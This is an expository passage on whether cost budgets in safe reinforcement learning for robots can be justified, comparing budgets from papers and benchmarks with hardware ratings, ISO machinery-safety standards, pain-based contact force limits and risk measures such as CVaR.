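Even the limit inside the cost function can depend on the task rather than the hardware. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a legged robot whose motors have a different torque cap for each task: 10 N·m for walking, 12 N·m for controlling its attitude in flight, and whatever the motors can produce for jumping. The robot's joint-angle limits do come from the hardware, because they keep the leg linkages from hitting each other, and a filter on the real robot also enforces them.

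*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets its limits at the motors' nominal torque and speed, which the motors can briefly exceed, and treats them as soft constraints. Limits set at the peak values would also come from hardware ratings, but far fewer steps would count as unsafe.

Some limits don't need a cost. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out that a simulator can cap a motor's torque directly, so the policy never trains with more than the motor can deliver. The force of the ground on a foot can't be capped this way because it depends on how the robot lands, so it needs a constraint during training for the policy to learn to land softly.

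A limit based on a motor's rating protects only the motor, so a limit meant to protect a person has to come from another source, such as safety standards for robots that work near people.

### Energy use and task success

Energy suits a cumulative budget better than torque does, because a battery runs down. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the energy consumption of BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, and found that it walked on less than half the energy of a policy trained with PPO. They tuned the threshold with a linear search, adjusting it in small steps to find low consumption and stable walking, rather than deriving it from the battery. Even so, the threshold is in units that an engineer can interpret. They could instead have derived it from a requirement. For example, a robot with a 100 watt-hour battery that has to work for two hours can use 50 watts on average.

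Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, avoid a cost budget by setting a minimum level of task success and minimising the cost. For Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, they required a forward speed and minimised power. The user therefore chooses a speed, which the job may dictate, instead of a power limit. At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the average power penalty was 143 watts, compared with 251 watts for the best fixed weighting of speed against power.

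Bohez and colleagues also trained a real Sawyer arm to move a cube to a target while keeping it in a camera's view. The cube had to be visible 95% of the time, which allows 1.5 seconds out of sight in a 30-second episode. They give no reason for choosing 95%, and briefly losing sight of the cube does no damage in this task. If the arm relied on the camera to avoid a person, the designer could base the limit on how far the person might move while out of view. This would limit the length of each gap, which a percentage does not do.

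### A budget derived from a probability

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a hardware experiment that doesn't leave the budget to tuning. It calculates the budget from δ, the acceptable probability that an episode contains any violation.

If U_t is 1 when step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, then

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[U₀ + U₁ + … + U_T]

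The probability of a violation during an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, which is the episode cost. Keeping this cost at or below δ therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below δ. For a probability of 1%, the budget is 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, or 0.00002 per step in a 10-second episode at 50 steps per second. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can't exceed 1.

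The rule is conservative when violations last a long time. If each fall puts the robot outside its limits for 50 steps, a budget of 0.01 allows a fall in only one episode in 5,000, rather than one in 100. Mestres and colleagues also tried constraining the probability of a violation directly, by scoring each episode as a whole as safe or unsafe, but learning tended to stall.

The researchers found that a discount factor below 1 worked better in practice, but discounting weakens the guarantee, so they derive a correction for it. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, for example, the guaranteed maximum probability rises from the chosen 1% to about 30%. A designer can restore the 1% by making the budget about 30 times smaller.

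In one set of experiments, a G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone learned to fly between moving obstacles. The policies were then run on the real machines. The limits inside the cost function are physical quantities. For instance, while the G1 walks, its base must stay at least 0.67 metres high and tilt no more than 0.35 radians sideways. The real drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. But the experiments did not meet all the conditions of the theory, including the number of episodes it requires per update, so δ was a target failure rate for training and was not proven to hold on the robots.

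Their method derives the budget from a statement that a user can understand, such as "no more than one fall in 100 episodes". Someone has to choose the allowed fall rate, δ, because the hardware does not determine it. The choice depends on how bad a fall would be and how often the robot will run.

### ATACOM keeps every action within the limits

If engineers know the limits and how the robot moves, they can prevent violations instead of rationing them. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, do this with a method called ATACOM, which changes the set of actions available to the policy:

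1. Write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0. For a joint that must stay below 2 radians, k is the joint angle minus 2.
2. Add a variable μ for the remaining margin, so that k(s) + μ = 0. At 1.5 radians, μ is 0.5.
3. Let the policy choose only among movements that keep this equation true. The margin can shrink only slowly when it is already small, so the joint slows down as it nears the limit.
4. Use a model of the robot to convert the chosen movement into a motor command.

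The states that satisfy the equation form the constraint manifold, and the robot is only allowed to move along it. Even a random exploratory action is therefore safe in theory, so the robot can learn on real hardware from the first episode.

Liu and colleagues based the constraints for a KUKA arm that plays air hockey on the geometry of the robot and the table. Fourteen constraints keep the arm's seven joints within their ranges, and seven more keep the arm from hitting the table or its edges. A policy trained in simulation scored on 12% of shots with the real arm. After 3,000 episodes of further training on the arm, which took about 24 hours, it scored on 71%, and the largest violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

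Small violations still occurred in 0.1% of training episodes in simulation with an accurate model of the arm, mainly because the controller acts only 50 times a second and the arm does not follow commands perfectly. They became more common when the model overestimated the arm's top speed. An engineer can reduce such errors with a faster controller or a wider margin, but a policy trained with a positive budget may cross the limit whenever doing so earns reward.

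ATACOM works less well when the robot controls only part of the situation. In a simulated test with ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed, the robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of episodes. When it had to estimate the obstacles' speeds from noisy positions, the success rate fell to 58%. People are hard to model for the same reason. ATACOM also considers only one step at a time, so a robot can get trapped between obstacles. Liu and colleagues suggest using a cumulative cost to avoid such long-term problems.

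### Ratings, tuning and wear

Here are the two numbers from each experiment, with the reason given for the second:

| Experiment | Cost | Limit inside the cost function | Budget or allowance | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues, PR2 | Unsafety rate times torque cap | Largest tilt without risk of spilling | 1.3 | None |
| Bohez and colleagues, Sawyer | Cube out of view | Camera detects no marker | 5% of the time | None |
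| Kim and colleagues, Raibo | Share of joints out of range | Motor specifications for speed and torque | 0.025 | Zero is hard to meet |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues, Solo-12 | Torque above the limit | 3 N·m, from the actuators | None | Replaced by termination probabilities |
| Huang and colleagues, BRUCE | Energy used | None | Found by linear search | Low energy use with stable walking |
| Mestres and colleagues, G1 and Crazyflie | Steps outside the safe set | Height, tilt, distance to obstacles | δ per episode | Bounds the chance of any violation |
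| Liu and colleagues, KUKA arm | None | Joint ranges and table geometry | No violations allowed | Safety at every step |

The hypothesis holds for Kim and colleagues' work and for the Solo-12 work, where the torque limit came from the machine and the researchers tuned how often the robot exceeded it. It also holds for Held and colleagues' experiment, although the physical limit there is a property of the cup. It does not hold for Mestres and colleagues' budget, which follows from a chosen probability, or for ATACOM, which needs no budget. None of the researchers set a budget by measuring how much overload the hardware could take.

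For motors, this would often be possible. A motor can exceed its nominal torque for a short time because it takes time to heat up, and the heat in its windings grows roughly with the square of torque. Suppose a robot normally runs its motors at 80% of nominal torque and sometimes needs twice the nominal torque. If p is the fraction of time at the higher level, average heating stays within the rating when

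4p + 0.64(1 − p) ≤ 1

which gives p ≤ 0.107. The motor could spend about 11% of its time at double torque, as long as no single burst lasted long enough to overheat it. The budget would need to apply to each motor separately and over a period shorter than the motor takes to heat up, because an average over 12 joints or many episodes could hide one that burns out.

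## Does acceptable-risk reasoning support the chosen budgets?

An engineer can use a motor's rating and how it heats up to work out how much overload it can take. For injuries to people, the equivalent limit is a tolerable risk, and machinery designers follow a standard procedure to decide whether a machine meets it.

Ray and colleagues cite safety engineering practice as a reason for using constraints. They argue that making a system safe means avoiding harm, which in practice means keeping the system away from hazards, and that a constraint expresses this directly. This is a good reason to have a cost budget, but it supports setting the budget at 25, or at 20% of a baseline's cost, only if safety engineers would arrive at such a number.

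### How engineers decide what is tolerable

The general standard for designing safe machines is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of its next edition, sets out these steps:

1. Describe how people will use the machine, where and for how long, including misuse that the designer can foresee.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations that expose people to them.
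3. Estimate the risk of each one, which combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can get out of the way.
4. Decide whether the risk needs to be lower.
5. If so, reduce it, and check the machine again.

When a robot arm packs boxes beside a worker, one hazard is that the arm traps the worker's hand against the table. The harm could be a bruise or a broken finger, depending on the force. Harm is more likely if the worker often reaches into the box while the arm is moving. To reduce the risk, the engineer first changes the design, for example by limiting the arm's force or widening the gap between the arm and the table so that a hand can't get trapped. Guards and sensors come second and warnings last, because safeguards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

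This procedure does not always produce a number. ISO accepts that many designers can only estimate risk qualitatively, and advises them to focus on reducing risk instead of estimating it precisely. It would therefore be unfair to expect a simulated benchmark to have an exact accident rate.

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still in force and has the same basic procedure, as ISO's *Safety of machinery* catalogue entry shows. The vote on the October 2025 draft failed, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a third draft, whose public comment period ended in September 2026.

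The October draft defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, in line with society's current values and meeting at least the legal requirements. A note adds that this is usually the level at which neither further feasible measures nor more spending would reduce the risk significantly. Under a related principle in British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an operator has to keep reducing a risk until the cost and trouble of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

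A cost budget works differently, because Lagrangian training lowers the weight on safety once a policy is within the budget. Under ALARP, a designer who could cut the cost from 24 to 2 with little sacrifice would have to do so. In Spoor and colleagues' running tasks, the gradient-updated method lost little return when the budget fell from 400 to 25. Under ALARP, someone who kept the higher budget would have to explain why such a small gain in return justified the extra speeding.

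On the goal task, the same method lost most of its return when the budget was cut from 25 to 10, so an operator would have a better case for stopping at 25. But the operator would first have to show that the risk at 25 was tolerable, because ALARP does not justify an unacceptable risk.

ISO also lets designers compare a machine's risks with those of a similar machine, which resembles setting a budget relative to a baseline. However, that machine must comply with the safety standard for its type, and the two machines must have comparable hazards, uses and technical specifications. SafeVLA's baseline, FLaRe, is an uncertified research model, so a designer could not use its collision rate this way.

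### Contact limits from pain experiments

For industrial robots, ISO 10218 adds detailed requirements to the general procedure. The third edition of its first part, *Robotics* (2025), applies to workplaces where the public is excluded and the people near the robot are working adults. It would not cover SafeVLA's household robot or a delivery robot in a hospital corridor with visitors.

Some industrial robots work next to people without a fence, so ISO limits how hard they may press or strike a person. The limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the second part of ISO 10218, which contains force and pressure limits, as IBF Solutions notes. The values may change. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) said they would probably evolve, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor project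 on contact thresholds that began in June 2025.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the values that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. These are some of the force limits, in newtons:

| Part of the body | Trapped by the robot | Struck and free to move away |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | No separate limit |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
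| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 |

The force limits come from a review of 180 publications on injuries and are meant to keep the effects of contact below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers pressed a small block against each of 100 people until the pressure began to hurt. DGUV used the third quartile of the results for each part of the body.

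If the limit is the third quartile of these thresholds, about three quarters of the people tested had begun to feel pain at or below it. A designer who wanted to spare 95% of workers any pain would use the fifth percentile instead. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, present a model that calculates the limit for any chosen percentile of a mixed group of men and women. To build it, they tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, for instance by swinging a weighted pendulum at them a little faster each time until it hurt slightly.

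The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are not settled. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain began below them, using the same third-quartile measure. Even with good data, someone has to decide whether to base a limit on pain or injury and how many workers it should protect. Those choices are also debatable, but a worker can understand what they mean for a hand caught under a robot arm, while it is much harder to say what 25 units of cost mean for anyone.

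In reinforcement learning terms, 140 newtons is a limit inside the cost function. DGUV's guidance has no allowance that corresponds to a positive cost budget. If a measured contact exceeds the force or pressure limit, the system does not meet the requirements, and the designer has to reduce the force or change the design. A robot that pressed a worker's hand with 200 newtons would fail even if it did so only 25 times per episode. The designer also has to minimize contacts that stay below the limits.

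### Failure rates per hour

Safety engineers do use numerical failure rates for the safeguards themselves. If a robot relies on a force sensor to stop its arm, engineers can grade the sensor and its control circuit by how often they may fail dangerously. ISO 13849-1 has performance levels from a to e for this, and IEC 62061 has safety integrity levels from 1 to 3. The ranges below come from *PL (Performance Level)* by Keyence and *IEC 62061* by Pilz, both equipment makers. Keyence uses the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1, which ISO has since revised.

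| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

DGUV recommends level d for robots that share space with workers. This level allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

These rates can't be compared directly with a cost budget. They measure how often the safeguard fails, for example when a circuit no longer stops the arm, and a failure may injure nobody if the worker is elsewhere. A cost budget limits how often the robot does something unsafe. To convert either number into an injury rate, an engineer has to know how often the event leads to harm.

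### Does safety have a saturation point?

Ray and colleagues' second argument is that safety has a saturation point and the budget is set there. This sounds similar to ISO's note on tolerable risk but has a different basis. Under the note, an engineer stops when the remaining measures would hardly reduce the risk. At a saturation point, a designer would stop even if reducing the cost further were easy and free, because nobody would be noticeably safer.

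This is true of some kinds of harm. A motor that already runs well below its heat rating gains little from running cooler, so a heat budget could be set at a real saturation point. But if each collision with a person has the same small chance of causing an injury, halving the number of collisions halves the expected number of injuries, all the way down to zero, so no positive number of collisions stands out as the right budget.

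Ray and colleagues' cost rate rests on a similar assumption, that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. On that assumption, a policy that lowers its cost from 24 to 2 removes about 92% of the risk. The two arguments are compatible only if the risk at a cost of 25 is too small to matter, and the paper does not estimate that risk.

To find a saturation point, researchers would have to plot harm against cost and see where the curve flattens. Safety Gym can't provide the data for this because its hazards do nothing to the robot. The running tasks have the same problem, since the simulator records that a robot went too fast but not whether that caused any harm.

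The experiments with several budgets don't show where extra safety stops helping people, because they plot return against cost. A bend in that curve shows only where extra safety starts to reduce the robot's return sharply. None of the benchmarks described in the earlier sections shows that its budget lies at this saturation point.

Even if saturation points exist, they presumably differ between bumping a vase and driving into a moving object, so a single budget may not fit both. Safety Gym's simulator outputs a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, so a designer could set a budget for each cost instead of combining the costs as Ray and colleagues did.

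### From tolerated harm to a budget

A short calculation connects a cost budget to a tolerable level of harm. Suppose people will tolerate H harms per hour of operation. The robot runs n episodes per hour with an average episode cost of J_C, and each unit of cost leads to harm with probability q. The expected number of harms per hour is

n × J_C × q

Training keeps J_C at or below the budget d, so the harm rate stays within H if

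d ≤ H/(nq)

With a budget of 25 and one episode per minute (n = 60), the robot may accumulate 1,500 units of cost per hour. To keep harm to one case in a million hours, q has to be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means that no more than one unsafe step in 1.5 billion could hurt someone.

This example is only an illustration. Safety Gym's robots have no real counterpart that runs 60 episodes an hour, and one harm in a million hours is a strict target, similar in size to the failure rates for safeguards. For minor harm, such as a broken cup, an owner might accept one case in 100 hours. The table gives the largest budget for each target, still with 60 episodes per hour:

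| Chance that one unit of cost causes harm | One harm in a million hours | One harm in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000017 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.017 | 167 |
| 1 in a billion | 17 | No limit needed |

The last entry needs no limit because the formula gives a budget of about 167,000, while a 1,000-step episode with 0/1 costs can total at most 1,000. A budget of 25 can therefore be far too loose or needlessly strict, depending on what an unsafe step does.

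The benchmark papers discussed so far give the budget d, the measured cost J_C and usually the number of steps in an episode. For a physical robot, a reader can estimate n if the paper also gives the number of steps per second. But these papers give neither H nor q, so nobody can check their budgets with the formula. The experiment on a PR2 arm came closer because it set an explicit damage limit, but its designers assumed the relation between unsafe steps and damage instead of measuring it.

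Engineers could estimate q for some tasks by combining a trained policy with the contact limits. They could let the robot work beside an instrumented dummy and measure the force of every contact. If 2 contacts in 1,000 exceed the limit for that part of the body, the chance of a painful contact is 0.002. Suppose the workers accept one such contact in 1,000 hours. At 60 episodes per hour, the robot may then touch the dummy about once in 120 episodes:

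0.001/(60 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0083 contacts per episode

A simulator that assigns a cost to each step of contact would count a long contact several times. If the average contact lasts five steps, the cost budget would be five times as large, about 0.042.

SafeVLA's largest budget is 8.67 units per Fetch errand, so a home robot that runs ten errands a day could accumulate about 31,600 units in a year. By the formula, an owner who would tolerate one broken object or injury a year could accept this budget only if no more than about one unit in 31,600 caused such harm. That would be a demanding requirement, because many of the units come from the robot hitting things with enough contact to risk damaging its own hardware.

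Safeguards can make a larger budget tolerable by lowering q. Imagine a monitor that stops the arm before any contact becomes harmful. If the monitor fails at the worst rate allowed for level d, and a fault stays hidden until a yearly inspection, it will be out of order for about 0.4% of the time on average:

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 hours/2 ≈ 0.0044

The same unsafe steps would then cause harm about 230 times less often, so the formula would allow a budget about 230 times as large. This assumes that a working monitor catches every dangerous movement, which is hard to guarantee for accidents such as a robot knocking over a pot of boiling water. The policy's budget would also depend on the quality of equipment outside the policy, so the same trained policy could be acceptable in one factory and unacceptable in another.

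Another weakness is that the formula treats every unit of cost as equally dangerous. A designer can avoid this by estimating a separate q for each kind of event and adding up the expected harms. Severe and minor harm also each need their own H, for the same reason that the gas canister and the furniture need separate budgets.

Testing for harm directly would take too long when H is small. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about three million hours without an injury to show that the true rate is below one in a million hours. ISO also warns that a machine with no recorded accidents is not necessarily low in risk.

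### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

Some criteria take account of how cost is spread over episodes, which an average hides. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode:

P(episode cost ≥ C) ≤ δ

Someone has to choose both C, the cost at which an episode counts as bad, and δ, the allowed probability of a bad episode. The rule that Mestres and colleagues derived for their G1 humanoid is the case where C is 1, so any violation makes the episode bad.

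Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. The designer picks a fraction α of episodes, such as the worst tenth, and requires their average cost to stay within the budget. If α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α gets smaller, CVaR depends more on rare, high-cost episodes.

Suppose we test a policy for 100 episodes. It has a cost of 10 in 90 of them, 50 in nine, and 200 in one. The criteria give these results:

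| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Average cost | 15.5 |
| Chance of a cost of 25 or more | 10% |
| Chance of a cost of 100 or more | 1% |
| CVaR of the worst half | 21 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 65 |
| CVaR of the worst hundredth | 200 |

With a budget of 25, the policy passes on average cost and on the CVaR of the worst half of episodes, but fails on the CVaR of the worst tenth. It passes a chance constraint that allows a cost of 25 or more in 10% of episodes, but fails one that allows it in only 5%. The robot's behaviour is the same in every row, so its safety rating depends on levels that the designer must choose.

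Two algorithms, WCSAC by Yang and colleagues and TRC by Kim and Oh, constrain CVaR during training. Both simplify the calculation by treating episode costs as normally distributed. If the costs have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR = μ + σ × φ(z)/α

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z is the point with a fraction α of the curve below it. With a standard deviation of 5 and a budget of 25, the mean can be at most 21.0 for the worst half, 16.2 for the worst tenth and 11.7 for the worst hundredth. Choosing α therefore changes how strict the constraint is in much the same way as choosing a lower budget. The normal curve is also a poor fit for a policy that is safe in most episodes and disastrous in a few, which is where CVaR would be most useful.

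Researchers may choose α for reasons unrelated to acceptable risk. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) ran WCSAC with α = 0.5 because that setting had the best overall performance in the original WCSAC paper. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but a hospital that cared about the worst one in 100 deliveries would need a much smaller α, even if it made the robot slower.

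### Long violations and short ones

Eckel and colleagues object that cost totals also ignore how violations are spread within an episode. In their simulated task, an agent tries to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. One path stays in the zone for eight steps in a row. Another has a similar total cost but keeps crossing the edge, so it never spends more than three consecutive steps inside.

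They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of training episodes, keep the largest result.
3. Average these results over one part of training, such as the first third.

The measure can also be restricted to the worst batches, as with CVaR. Episodes in the circle task last at most 50 steps. If both paths use all 50, their longest runs score 0.16 and 0.06.

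Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation is more harmful than a few occasional ones. They add that an agent learns more by exploring near the edge of the forbidden zone, because it gets a better estimate of where the edge is.

The contact limits give the first argument some support, since they allow twice as much force when a robot strikes a hand that is free to move away as when it traps one. The argument also works for heat, since holding a hand on a hot plate for eight seconds is worse than touching it briefly eight times. It works badly if the damage happens on first contact. A car that hits eight pedestrians for one step each does more harm than a car that hits one pedestrian and stays in contact for eight steps, but the first car would have the lower EMCC.

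EMCC is a way to compare training runs and has no built-in limit for what is acceptable. A limit of 0.1 would accept only the second path, while a limit of 0.2 would accept both. To use it as a safety requirement, a designer would have to know how long the robot can stay in the zone before it causes harm. For a hot surface, burn data could provide that time. Dividing by episode length would then be a mistake, because a burn depends on the number of seconds of exposure.

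### Harm data in robot benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks draw on standards or physical damage to define unsafe events. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 24 vision-language-action policies on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. They took their limits from standards, hardware ratings, physical references and earlier benchmarks, not from the behaviour of the policies they tested. For example, they limited contact force to 200 newtons, a value based on ISO/TS 15066, and joint torque to 87 newton-metres.

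This avoids the main problem with relative budgets, since a policy's clumsiness can't loosen its limits. The link to harm is still indirect, because the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are for contact with people and the simulated scenes contain none. If a person were present, 200 newtons would exceed the limits for a trapped hand, chest or face, in the face's case by a factor of three. Fan and colleagues say their values are simulator proxies and should not serve as certification limits.

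They also measure severity, which a 0/1 cost leaves out. Contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both break the 200-newton limit, but the severity score rises from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400, so the first scores 0.005 and the second scores 1. ISO's definition of risk includes both severity and probability, so using this score is closer to engineering practice than counting unsafe steps. The upper end of the scale is a heuristic based on the factor of two between the limits for trapping a person and striking one. A score of 1 does not represent the same amount of harm for every kind of limit.

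Fan and colleagues report how often policies break the limits but set no budget for it. Each of the 15 tabletop policies with an average success rate above 90% was unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. To compare these rates with a tolerable level of harm, a reader has to choose that level and estimate how many of the unsafe episodes would hurt someone.

*OopsieVerse* is a benchmark that converts contact forces, heat and spilled liquid into damage to each object. Every object has a health score from 0 to 100, and a task counts as safely completed only if all scores stay above 95. A loss of five health points is easier to interpret than 25 units of cost. But the designers chose each object's damage settings by hand, and an owner might accept a five-point loss for a saucepan but not for an heirloom.

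### Budgets that only compare algorithms

Researchers can reply that a benchmark's budget does not need to match a tolerable injury rate, because a shared budget can still separate good algorithms from bad ones. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym's environments as inspired by practical safety issues in robotics, though not exact simulations of them.

This reply is convincing for claims about algorithms, but accepting it means giving up the saturation argument as a defence of 25 in particular. Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, a policy with a cost of 26 ranks below every policy with a cost of 24, whatever their returns. That rule would have a safety justification if 25 marked the point where safety stopped improving. If 25 is only a threshold for comparing algorithms, the rule is a convention, and a cost of 26 is not meaningfully more dangerous than a cost of 24.

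Papers should therefore describe such results as "within a budget of 25", which is what the experiment measured, rather than "safe", which suggests that someone has compared the remaining risk with a tolerable level. Fan and colleagues handle this well by defining their safety rate as compliance with the limits that apply to a task and stating that it is not certified physical safety.

The reply no longer works when researchers present a trained policy as ready for homes or workplaces, because the budget then affects how often people and their belongings get hit. For a household robot with a budget of 8.67 collisions per errand, the first thing to measure would be how many of those collisions break something or hurt someone.
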